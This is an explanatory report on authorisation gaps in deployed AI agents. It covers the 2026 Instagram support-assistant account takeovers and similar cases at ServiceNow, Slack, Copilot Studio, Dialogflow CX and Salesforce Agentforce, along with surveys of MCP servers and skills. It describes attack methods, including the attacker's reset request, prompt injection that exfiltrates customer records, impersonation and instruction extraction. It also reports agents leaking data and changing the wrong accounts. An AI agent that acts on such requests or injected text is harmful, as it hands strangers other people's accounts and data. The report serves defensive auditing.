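# Authorisation Gaps in Deployed AI Agents: How Common They Are and How to Audit for Them

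## What went wrong at Instagram, and what an authorisation gap is

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model can operate other software as well as write text. Companies use conversational agents in customer support to look up records, change account details, issue refunds and reset passwords. A human support worker has to find out who is asking before doing any of these things, and software that does the same work needs the same precaution somewhere in it. An authorisation gap is a path by which an agent performs an action or reveals data without a reliable check that the requester, meaning the person or program the agent acts for, is entitled to it.

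Instagram had an authorisation gap in the spring of 2026. In March its owner, Meta (2026), announced an AI support assistant that could take actions for users, such as resetting passwords. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of their Facebook and Instagram accounts, at first in select cases in the United States and Canada. On 5 June Meta wrote to state attorneys general about a breach. In its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta calls the recovery tool High Touch Support and says that a locked-out user could ask it to email a password reset link to an address the user supplied. The system should have compared that address with the one on the account and rejected a mismatch, but it sent the link anyway. Anyone with access to that mailbox could then set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication,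 which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, six weeks later. The breach may have started earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relays a report that users of the messaging service Telegram had discussed the flaw since March.

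The Maine entry puts the number of people affected at 20,225. This is an upper bound on takeovers, though some press accounts wrote "at least 20,225". As SecurityWeek explains, Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Some of those resets may have been made by the real owners, using the tool as intended. Attackers could also trigger resets on accounts with two-factor authentication, though they could not get in, as Engadget clarified in a correction of 10 June. Meta's count leaves out those resets, which were failures of the same check, so it does not bound how often the check failed.

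One report suggests that two-factor authentication did not always stop the attack. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong claims to have lost a secondary account protected by two-factor authentication after Meta had announced a fix. But Meta's letter suggests otherwise, as does the hackers' own statement, reported by the security journalist Krebs (2026), that the method had failed on every account with a second factor. Wong's account may have been hacked some other way.

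### The dispute over the cause

The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, described a video in which an attacker opens a chat with the assistant and types "Just link my new email address", followed by the target's username and the attacker's own address. According to Krebs, the attacker beforehand used a VPN, which disguises a connection's origin, to appear to be near the target's home town, then requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. After the message, a one-time code arrived at the new address. *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the attacker pasted the code back into the chat and received a "Reset Password" button.

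(Meta's letter mentions an emailed link where the video shows a code and a button. The two descriptions agree on the point that matters, which is where the message went.)

Entering the code showed that the requester controlled the mailbox, but not that the mailbox had any connection with the account. The attacker could pass this check because the mailbox was their own.

According to most press accounts, hackers tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs, compares the chatbot to a human support worker who falls for a plausible story. Schneier, a security technologist, concludes that chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application" because Meta may block one tactic, but there are many others, and nobody can block them as a class. Meta disagrees, writing that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault was "a bug in a separate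 code path" that failed to check that the address matched the account.

In both the press's account and Meta's, a function that sends reset links received a request naming an unrelated address and sent a link. If the press is right, the attacker manipulated the model into requesting the link, and the reset system acted on the model's output without checking it. If Meta is right, the engineers had intended the system to check the model's output, but the check did not work.

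The evidence favours Meta's account of where the fault lay. The attacker's message contains very little trickery and resembles what a real customer with a new email address would write. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the case hardly qualified as an attack on the model and blamed Meta for wiring a support bot so that it could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". Meta's planned repair also fits its diagnosis. The company will fix the check at the "recovery entry point" before relaunching the tool, and it is reviewing similar recovery flows on its other platforms. It lists no change to the model or its instructions. Still, the phrase "functioned as intended" is convenient because it treats the broken check as separate from the tool, a distinction of little use to someone who has lost an account. Meta's letter also gives no technical detail of the bug, so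 the diagnosis rests on the company's word.

An auditor who believes the persuasion story will read the agent's instructions, try manipulative conversations and count refusals, while one who believes Meta will examine the function that sends the link, find out which values it compares, and call it directly without any chat. The function needs checking even if the persuasion story is true, because a model that refuses 99 such requests in 100 still lets in an attacker who asks a few hundred times.

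Calling the function directly also reveals whether a fix is only cosmetic. Meta announced on Monday 1 June that it had resolved the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* describes users losing accounts on the Tuesday. According to Android Authority, members of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had removed only the button that opened the chat and left the interface behind it reachable. Nobody has confirmed this, and Meta wrote that it removed the vulnerable code path from production the day the flaw was discovered. A tester who checked only the chat window could not have told whether the interface was still reachable.

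These problems also occur without AI. In 2025, attackers got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer by persuading its human help desk to reset an employee's credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a proper verification procedure.

### From chat message to database

A language model by itself produces only text. To let it act, developers give it descriptions of functions it may use. The model can then output a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The software around the model, often called the runtime, reads the tool call and carries it out.

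Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who a requester is, from authorisation, which decides what that requester may do. Account recovery is an awkward case because locked-out users cannot authenticate with a password as usual. The address on file is one of the few remaining links between the person and the account, which is why a single comparison against it mattered so much.

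Suppose an online shop has an AI support agent that looks up orders and issues refunds. Dana, signed in as customer 118, types, "Please refund order 5302 as store credit." Order 5302 cost £180 and belongs to customer 274, so the shop should refuse.

1. **The message arrives.** The chat server receives Dana's message together with her login session. It can authenticate her here, and does so correctly: the session belongs to customer 118.

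2. **The server prepares the model's input.** It combines the shop's instructions, the conversation and the list of available tools. A capability gate can stand at this point, meaning a control that decides which tools the agent has at all. Without a refund tool there could be no refund. But the shop wants its agent to give refunds, so the tool is on the list.

3. **The model outputs a tool call.** It reads `issue_refund(order=5302, amount=180, method="store_credit")`. The shop may have instructed the model to refund only a customer's own orders, and the model may usually comply. That is not a reliable check, because everything else in the conversation influences the output as well.

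4. **The runtime receives the tool call.** Typically it confirms that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. Dana's request passes, since 5302 is a perfectly good order number. Per-call authorisation can stand here: a check, made outside the model before each tool call runs, that this requester may do this action to this object. The runtime would look up the owner of order 5302, find customer 274, compare that with customer 118 from the session, and stop.

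5. **The runtime contacts the payments service.** It logs in with a service account, a non-human account whose credentials the agent uses to reach other systems. Because the agent serves every customer, this account may refund any order. If the runtime sends nothing else, Dana has dropped out of the request and the payments service has no means of checking her entitlement. If the runtime passes on proof that it is acting for customer 118, the service can compare owner and requester itself.

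6. **The database records the refund.** It marks order 5302 as refunded and adds £180 to Dana's balance. Even here a rule could reject any credit where the order and the balance belong to different customers.

If there is no working comparison at steps 4 to 6, the shop has an authorisation gap, even though authentication at step 1 and the capability gate both worked correctly. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the requester and can be led to use it on the requester's behalf. The term long predates language models. Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* illustrates it with a medical assistant that reveals other patients' records, and warns against looking for the root cause in the chatbot's instructions.

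In this example, the customer number has to come from the session. If the developers had made it another argument for the model to fill in, Dana could have typed "I am customer 274", and the check at step 4 would have passed because it would have compared 274 with 274.

A reviewer also cannot tell from the tool call whether it is legitimate. If customer 274 had typed Dana's sentence, the model could have produced the same call and the refund would have been right. *SudoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, uses pairs of cases in which the prompt, the tool and the object stay the same, but the caller's identity changes and so does the correct outcome. Filters that examine only the wording of requests may therefore lack the information needed to tell whether a request is authorised.

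Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested the difference between steps 2 and 4. The experiment used LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, to connect a mock back end to a tool that changes the bank account receiving a merchant's payouts. Mellafe Zuvic sent a fixed tool call that named an attacker's account, standing in for the output of a manipulated model. By default, LangChain found the tool, passed the argument along and changed the account. When the same call went through a per-call check that Mellafe Zuvic had designed, the check denied it because the account was not on a list of verified accounts, and the tool never ran. The experiment shows that a valid tool name and a well-formed argument are no evidence that a call is authorised. It used one planted call against a mock back end, so it cannot show how often real agents go wrong.

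Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the list of verified accounts come from the model's output, directly or indirectly, because the text that corrupts the tool call could otherwise corrupt the list too. Instagram's recovery system had a simpler fault. It had a trustworthy record, the address on file, but sent the link without a working check against it.

### Prompt injection is a separate problem

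Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is a way of getting a model to output a bad tool call, whereas an authorisation gap concerns what happens to the tool call afterwards. Injection is a real and persistent weakness, and because it gets most of the attention, people tend to blame it for every agent failure.

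An experiment in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) shows the difference between prompt injection and an authorisation gap. The researchers tested agents that operate a web browser while the user is signed in. A two-sentence note on a page could steer such an agent into approving a stranger's access to the user's account, or into registering an address to which a service would send automatic notifications. The researchers then moved the check to the service. Before the agent started, they set the service to accept only the access grant or address named in the user's task. In all 70 attack runs, the injection still made the agent send the attacker's request, but the service rejected it. Legitimate requests went through in every control run. The result depends on the service receiving a trustworthy statement of the task, and many services today have no way to receive one.

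*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) shows that harm can also occur with no injection and no attacker. The researchers ran 13 agents through 87 customer-service conversations. With the original data, no agent changed the wrong account. The researchers then added a second customer with the same name, listed first, and each agent silently wrote to the wrong person's account in 11 to 20 of the conversations. Much of the problem came from the customer lookup tool. A more complete lookup cut the silent errors to two or fewer for 11 of the 13 agents.

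Asking the user a question is a weak check if the agent will go ahead on any answer. Agents sometimes questioned the account and then changed it anyway. The most capable models did this in 14 cases, and in none of them did the user's answer single out the account or authorise the change. In ten of the 14, the reply fitted both customers equally well.

The Instagram case falls between these experiments, because there were attackers but they simply asked the assistant for what they wanted, without planting hidden instructions. A security team that tested the assistant only with injected text could have passed it without finding the gap. Per-call authorisation refuses a forbidden call whatever caused it. Mellafe Zuvic makes this point about deliberately poisoned models, whose forbidden calls are refused in the same way as calls produced by injected text. The argument also applies to honest mistakes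 and to plain requests from the wrong person.

### Excessive agency

Security teams are most likely to meet this problem as "excessive agency", a category from OWASP, a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, whatever caused those outputs. The entry lists three root causes. An agent has excessive functionality when it has tools it does not need. It has excessive permissions when its tools have more access to other systems than the task requires, such as an extension that should read a single user's documents but connects through an account with access to everybody's. It has excessive autonomy when it can take a high-impact action without independent verification.

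Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the rankings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of recorded incidents for that edition. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said in the same announcement that excessive agency was the category where the experts' judgement most clearly matched the recorded incidents. This is good evidence that agents with too much power cause trouble in practice, but it is not a count of authorisation gaps, because the category is broader and groups problems differently.

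An agent has excess privilege when it holds access that its task does not need. Excess privilege and an authorisation gap can each occur without the other. A shop's agent might have an unnecessary tool for deleting orders, but there is no gap if every use is properly checked. High Touch Support needed the power to send reset links to do its job, so an auditor removing unnecessary tools would have left that one in place. MITRE's *CWE-250*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, gives "excessive agency" as another term for running with more privilege than necessary. It mentions excessive functionality and permissions but not autonomy, so the Instagram failure would hardly count as excessive agency on that narrow reading.

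OWASP's recommended defences explain the Instagram case better than its list of causes does. OWASP recommends that downstream systems authorise actions themselves, checking every request against policy, instead of relying on a model to decide what is allowed. At Instagram, that would have meant comparing two email addresses before sending the link.

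## Other agents found with such gaps

Besides the authorisation gap in Instagram's assistant, researchers in 2025 and 2026 found gaps in software that large companies use for internal support, customer-service agents that answer email, assistants for office workers, and a Google service for building chatbots. Only the Instagram gap has reported victims, but the lack of reports is weak evidence that the others weren't misused, because Meta took six weeks to notice the Instagram breach.

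Different checks failed in these cases, and an auditor who tests for one kind of failure can easily miss another.

### A false identity accepted as real

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle help-desk tickets, equipment orders and other internal requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed workflows written by developers. Employees can also reach the chatbot from other services, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow then has to verify that the program passing on a message is genuine, which it can do by checking a secret that the program presents. It also has to identify the employee who wrote the message, which it does by linking the outside user to a ServiceNow account.

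Both checks were too weak in the connections that ServiceNow added for its AI agents. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that these connections came with the same secret for every customer. Anyone with the secret could link themselves to an account by giving the owner's email address, without a password or second factor. ServiceNow then treated the conversation as the owner's, even if the owner was an administrator.

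According to Costello, the impersonation alone would have done little damage, because an attacker could at best have sent support staff a misleading message in someone else's name, without seeing the reply. The AI agents made it far more serious. Costello found an internal route to any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run. It worked even if the company had not connected the agent to a chat channel, a step that most people who knew the platform believed was required. ServiceNow had also given every customer an example agent that could create records in any database table, including those that list users and their roles. In Costello's demonstration, an outsider with no login gained a new administrator account.

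The example agent did ask for confirmation before it created each record, but it asked the person in the conversation, who was the impostor.

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. By 30 October ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts, and it gave the update to customers who run their own copies. It also replaced the secret and withdrew the example agent. The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The security news site The Hacker News reported no evidence of misuse. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) reproduces the catalogue entry, which includes a mid-January assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed exploitation as "none".

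The danger was almost certainly real, given ServiceNow's own severity score, but AppOmni sells protection for this kind of software, and its description of the flaw as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found is partly salesmanship. Costello rightly calls the repairs "point-in-time fixes", because companies can still build equally powerful agents and equally lax connections of their own. Costello therefore advises them to require a second factor whenever an outside user links to an account, to review agents before deployment and to switch off unused ones.

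ServiceNow classified the flaw as CWE-250, running with more privilege than necessary. That describes the example agent well enough, but even if a company had deleted the agent, strangers could still have posed as its administrators. Per-call authorisation would not have protected the company either, because the check would have treated the stranger as an administrator, and administrators may create users. In the shop example from the previous section, this is as if the chat server had mistaken Dana for customer 274 at step 1. She would then have passed every later comparison.

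Customer-service agents have accepted false identities too. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes attacks on such agents that earned more than $50,000 over a few weekends in bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, presented the attacks that year at DEF CON 34, a large hacker conference.

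Some of the agents worked by email and took the sender's address as proof of who was writing, although senders can forge it. Mail systems' defences against forgery do not help if the mail system verifies one address and the agent looks up the account belonging to another. In some instances the attacker could also receive the agent's reply, with the victim's data in it. The harm depends on the agent's tools, which may let it edit a profile, read out billing statements or move money.

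Another agent asked for better proof. Before changing a customer's phone number, it sent a code to the email address on the account and required the customer to enter it. Instagram's tool should have done the same. The agent also limited the number of wrong guesses, but it did not tie the limit firmly to the account, so an attacker could get extra attempts.

An automated phone line was easier to break into. The researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number, for which there are only 10,000 possibilities. Phone lines matter to an audit of chat agents because both often give access to the same account. An attacker who can't provide the code a chat agent requires can instead call a phone line that accepts a guessable number.

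In another case, the attacker signed in as themselves but still obtained another customer's profile. The agent built its request to the company's database from text the attacker supplied, and the database interpreted that text as identifying the other customer. The shop avoids this mistake by taking Dana's customer number from her session. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe an agent that mistook part of a customer's own email for earlier staff approval, and so granted a $4,200 refund.

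These cases are the most like Instagram's, because they involve strangers, customer accounts and agents built to help with those accounts. The evidence is thinner than for ServiceNow. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies, report no fixes or misuse, and mix what happened on live systems with what could happen on similar ones. The bounties are the best confirmation, since companies seldom pay for flaws they don't think are real. But the article does not break down the $50,000, and some of the attacks it covers were prompt injections, so the total does not show how many agents failed an identity check.

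### The agent's rights used in place of the requester's

Slack, a workplace chat service, records which employee typed each message, so an agent that works inside Slack starts with good information about who is asking. It can still lose track of who asked when it contacts another system.

Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports on a month of simulated attacks against two agents in everyday use at work. Saturday assisted with IT and security, and DevBot helped software developers. The agents acted through service accounts that had more permissions than the employees making the requests. Other systems therefore applied the service account's permissions and never checked the employee's, as can happen at step 5 of the shop example.

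The agents also leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data in Slack threads with several participants. A customer-service chat normally has one requester, but a thread can have several, who may have different access rights. An agent that treats the thread as one long conversation cannot reliably determine whose mailbox it may open or who will read its answer.

Beede also found that access to GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, continued after a user had explicitly disconnected it. A check against an old record of the user's earlier permission would still pass, so a reliable check has to confirm that the permission is in force at the time of the call.

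Prompt injection during the test also exposed part of a service account's credentials. This is worse than leaking one person's password, because a service account often has access to many people's data. The testers also got an agent to post a convincing phishing message to a channel that all staff could read.

Beede's abstract does not mention any repairs or misuse, or say how often the attacks worked. An attacker would normally need to be in the company's Slack already, as an employee or with an employee's login, so these agents are harder for strangers to reach than Instagram's. But colleagues are not entitled to read each other's email, and if a company gives every employee an agent with a powerful service account, every employee in effect has that account's access.

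### A public agent connected to internal records

Microsoft promoted Copilot Studio, its product for companies to build their own agents, with the example of a customer-service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. In 2025 the security company Zenity built a replica of this agent and attacked it. The replica revealed its internal knowledge and the tools it could use, then gave out complete customer records.

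No real customers lost data, because Zenity had connected the replica to a Salesforce sandbox, a separate copy for testing (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*). Salesforce sells the databases in which many companies keep customer and sales records. The attack showed what an agent built to the published pattern would do. It does not show what McKinsey's own agent could reach, because Zenity set up the replica's connection itself.

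According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a post that accompanied the researchers' conference talk, Microsoft paid an $8,000 bounty and the injection they used no longer works. That fix addresses how the researchers took control of the agent, but the leak was so large because anyone could write to the agent and it could read every customer's record. If its lookup tool had returned only the sender's records, attackers who hijacked the agent could have obtained only their own data.

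Michael Bargury of Zenity, whom Mitchell quotes, calls the hijacking of agents "not a vulnerability you can fix" and says companies will have to manage it. If he is right, limiting what the tool can do protects better than blocking a single injection, because the limit works even when no one recognises the hostile text.

Mitchell also writes that more than 3,500 public agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks. This goes beyond the researchers' post, which reports finding over 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet but does not report testing them.

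### A builder's permission that reached other agents

The permissions given to an agent's developers can also leave a gap, one unrelated to the agent's conversations. Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building chatbots and voice assistants. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) lists customer support, financial services and health care among its uses. Developers define an agent's conversations in "playbooks" and can add their own code as "Code Blocks".

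Google ran all the Code Blocks in a customer's project in one shared environment. A project holds a customer's resources on Google's cloud and may include agents belonging to different teams. Daniel Reyhanian's *Rogue Agent* (Varonis, 2026) describes how somebody with permission to edit a single agent could use this environment to take over every other agent in the project that used Code Blocks. The attacker could read live conversations and make the agents send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password.

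A customer could limit the permission to one agent, and an administrator would reasonably have assumed that it only allowed editing that agent's content. It actually let the holder run almost any code alongside other agents' code, with no effective barrier between them. A company could have checked each agent separately, found that each had a sensible list of editors, and still have had five teams that could read each other's customer conversations.

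The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attack required a malicious insider or a stolen developer account, so a stranger on the internet could not have carried it out. The attacker also did not have to fool the model. In both respects the flaw is very different from Instagram's, where the attacker needed little more than a username and access to the chat.

Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. ServiceNow had fixed its flaw in a week, but it had to replace a secret and withdraw an agent, which is a much smaller job than separating programs that share an environment. Varonis and Google know of no misuse, but they would have had trouble detecting it because Google's logs did not record an attacker's change to the shared environment or the code added to it. The logs did record edits to playbooks, so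 customers can search for edits that nobody on their staff can explain.

Google fixed two related flaws in the same product. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let developers with permission to edit an agent's connections to outside services turn their rights over the agent into rights over the project. Google fixed it in February 2025. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) describes a missing authorisation check in the function for importing playbooks. Before Google patched it in March 2026, a user with certain roles could potentially have taken over a whole project. In all three cases Google had not kept builders within the rights they had been given, which makes Reyhanian's discovery look less like an isolated case.

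### Two failures that look similar

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for running AI agents on a company's customer records. In September 2026 Zenity published a set of weaknesses in it under the name SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how they combined. Many companies have a public web form for enquiries from potential customers, and Salesforce stores each enquiry as a record. An attacker could hide instructions in an enquiry. When an agent later processed the record in its normal work, it followed the instructions, looked up data such as company names and deal sizes, and sent them to the attacker by a route that Salesforce's filter on outgoing links missed.

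In both SalesBleed and the Copilot Studio demonstration, an outsider used prompt injection to obtain customer records, but the agents were working for different requesters. Zenity's researchers wrote to the Copilot Studio agent themselves, and it gave them records they had no right to see. The Agentforce agent was working for the company that owned the records, so its requester would have passed a check on who was entitled to read them. SalesBleed arose because the agent treated the contents of a record as instructions and because data could leave by an unguarded route.

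The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. If the company had a rule that an agent may read only what it needs for the enquiry it is handling, per-call authorisation could have enforced it and stopped much of the leak. In the browser experiments in the previous section, the service similarly accepted only what the user's task had named. But few companies write rules that narrow, and an auditor who looked only for requesters without entitlement would have found nothing wrong with Agentforce.

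Zenity told Salesforce about SalesBleed in June 2026, and Salesforce had repaired the filter by 18 August. Poireault mentions no misuse. Salesforce had dealt with an earlier leak, ForcedLeak, in much the same way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, it restricted agents to trusted web addresses and secured an expired domain that attackers could have used. SalesBleed then got around the address restriction. Blocking one route for leaks does not reduce what an agent can read, so the next unguarded route may leak just as much.

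Credit Nirvana collects debts for lenders in India, and its AI agents telephone borrowers about overdue loans. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) summarises two discoveries by the independent researcher Eaton Zveare. The AI call centre's website contained a secret key that any visitor could find and use to access 315,000 recorded calls. The company's main collections platform accepted a username sent by the visitor's browser without checking the proof of login that should have accompanied it. This flaw exposed 6.6 million accounts, some with identity cards and full credit reports.

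Zveare reported both flaws through India's national computer emergency team on 30 May 2026. Credit Nirvana fixed them on 2 June, the day it learned of them. David found no report that anyone else had used them.

The platform made the same mistake as ServiceNow, since both systems accepted an identity claim without proof. But an intruder would have reached Credit Nirvana's data directly through the company's web servers, not through an agent. The exposed pages included tools for managing the calling agents, so an intruder might also have misdirected the agents from the control panel. A conventional web security test should find both flaws, which a tester would miss by talking to the agents on the phone.

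### How closely the cases match Instagram's

At Instagram, an outsider made a plain request, and the system carried it out without a working check that the account belonged to the requester. The table ranks the other cases by how closely they resemble this one.

| Case | Check that failed | Match with Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents tested by Ayoub and De Ceukelaire | Proof that the person writing or calling owned the account | Very close. Outsiders reached customers' accounts through support channels. |
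| ServiceNow | Proof that the requester was the employee whose email address they gave | Close. An outsider could act as another user, but in a company's internal system and with a secret shared by all customers. |
| Copilot Studio replica | A limit on which records the agent could give to which requester | Partial. Outsiders could write to such an agent, but the researchers used prompt injection and test data. |
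| Slack agents | A comparison between the action and the employee's own rights | Partial. The same comparison was missing, but the requesters were inside the company. |
| Dialogflow CX | A barrier between the editors of one agent and the other agents in the project | Weak. The attacker needed a builder's permission and did not have to talk to an agent. |
| SalesBleed | Separation of stored data from instructions, and control of outgoing data | Different failure. The agent was working for a company entitled to the records. |
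| Credit Nirvana | Protection of a secret key, and proof of login on a website | Different failure. The data was reachable without going through an agent. |

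## How common the gaps are, and how an industry estimate could be made

Nobody knows what share of deployed customer-facing agents have authorisation gaps. We cannot estimate it from the cases in the previous section, because researchers chose targets where they hoped to find something and wrote up the attacks that worked. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many tested agents had no gaps.

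Three large studies from 2026 report how many items they examined, but they counted components for building agents rather than the agents that serve customers.

### Two counts of MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A company might use one to let its agents search a customer database. If the server is on the open internet and requires no credentials, anyone can call its tools without going through an agent.

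Zhou, Zhang and colleagues published the larger of two counts in May 2026, in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers then reviewed a random 100 of these and found only one that was not an MCP server.

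Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) required a fixed token or key, which works much like a password. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and grant a program limited access to an account.

An open server does little harm if there is nothing sensitive behind it. Zhou and colleagues inspected a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer-records system, which let anybody query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers do not say how many servers they inspected, so their finding can't be used to estimate how often open servers expose sensitive data.

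Servers that used OAuth were also vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account, typically after the user clicked a crafted link. The sample was far from random, because the researchers kept only servers that let new client programs register themselves automatically, and the most common flaws, present on 96.6% of the servers, were in that feature. They also excluded 316 servers because strict company access controls kept the researchers out.

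*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported a worse result in August: 380 of the 414 servers tested (91.8%) had no OAuth. Padilla gathered candidates from eleven sources, including software registries and internet scans, in four runs during July. This yielded 640 confirmed servers, and Padilla ran automated security tests on 414 of them.

A server without OAuth may still require a token or key, so this result doesn't mean that nine in ten servers are open to anyone. Padilla's discussion mislabels it as the rate of "unauthenticated servers". In one of the four runs, Padilla separately counted the servers that let a caller use their tools with no credential of any kind, and found 106 out of 464, or about 23%.

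| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No credential required | 40.55% of 7,973 | About 23% of 464 |

Padilla therefore found a larger share of servers without OAuth than Zhou and colleagues did, but a smaller share that were wide open. Selection probably explains much of the difference in OAuth. Padilla excluded servers that answered with an authentication error. A server that uses OAuth properly returns that error to a first request without credentials, so many OAuth servers will have been excluded. Padilla acknowledges that the excluded servers may differ from the tested ones and that the size of the bias is unknown.

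The difference in open servers is harder to explain, since the same selection should have raised Padilla's figure. The two searches used different sources at different times, and the population of servers changes fast. 41.6% of the servers Padilla confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later.

Neither study counted authorisation gaps. A server without authentication may have no such gap if it only gives out weather forecasts, and one that authenticates everybody can still let customer 118 refund customer 274's order. Padilla's list of vulnerability classes includes insufficient access control, which comes close to an authorisation gap, but the results table has no count for it.

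*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that obtain authorisation for one caller, store it, and then run later calls from a different agent under it. An attacker does not have to steal a credential. Authorising each call separately would block the later calls. Zhou and colleagues describe this reuse as common, and a survey that only checked whether a server had OAuth could not detect it.

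No one can convert a share of servers into a share of agents either, because one agent may use ten MCP servers and some servers may have no agent using them. A retailer's support agent may well reach the order database over a private network, where FOFA and Shodan cannot detect it, or without MCP.

### Over-privileged skills

A skill is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to teach an agent a task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. It classed a skill as over-privileged if, for some realistic request, the skill took a sensitive action that the request did not authorise or the task did not need. For example, one skill was supposed to record locally how many hours the user spent on focused work. When the user asked for a graph of the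 past week, its instructions also directed the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the user's command history for transmission.

The researchers' software maps a skill's possible actions, picks out suspicious ones and writes user requests that should trigger them. It then runs each request twice in an isolated environment, the second time with the suspicious action disabled. If the user still gets what they asked for, the action was unnecessary. A language model judges whether the user got what they asked for and whether the request authorised the action. This method classified 6,590 skills, or 9.6%, as over-privileged.

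Wu and colleagues checked the software in two ways, and the results are hard to reconcile. On 200 hand-labelled skills, it caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. At that false-alarm rate, nearly 4,000 of its 6,590 positives across the marketplaces would be wrong, and the true share of over-privileged skills would be about 4%. But when people reviewed 300 of the positives, they confirmed 94.16% after weighting, which would put the share above 9%.

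The harmless skills in the labelled set may have been unusually difficult, since the researchers chose them to cover a wide range of operations. Or the reviewers may have been too generous, because their review material included the software's explanation of its verdict. The discrepancy matters for any count of authorisation gaps, because when most of the things tested are sound, false alarms can make up a large part of the total even if their rate is low.

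Wu and colleagues measured excess privilege. The person making the request is normally the skill's user, who is entitled to read their own files and run commands on their own computer. Most of these skills could therefore be over-privileged without giving anyone access to another person's account.

### The closest study of customer-service agents

No published study seems to have drawn a random sample of deployed customer-service agents and tested whether they check who is asking. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026), a paper on chatbots that manipulate customers, reviews earlier audits of web chatbots, which looked for prompt injection and for misuse in stores that offer custom chatbots.

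Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, came closest to an industry estimate. They searched an archive of the public web from August 2024 for traces of 17 chatbot plugins and found 10,417 websites that used them. In one random subsample, 13 of 100 online shops with working chatbots had one that took in text written by outsiders, such as customer reviews, which an attacker could use for prompt injection. In another, the researchers tricked 219 of 300 chatbots into revealing their instructions.

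This is a good model for sampling, but it provides little evidence about authorisation. Kaya and colleagues left out larger commercial platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, where agents with access to customer accounts are more likely to run. Very few of the chatbots they studied could take any action. In April 2025, about 7,600 websites used the most popular plugin, and the researchers identified 144 chatbots on it with tools switched on. The plugin had only supported tools since February, so the number has probably grown a great deal.

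Of those 144 chatbots, 42 had tools that developers had built themselves, for jobs such as tracking orders. Authorisation gaps are most likely in these tools, but Kaya and colleagues did not test them because that would have required "invasive probing". Their decision was reasonable without the owners' permission, and it partly explains why nobody has the figure.

### Opinion surveys and bug bounties

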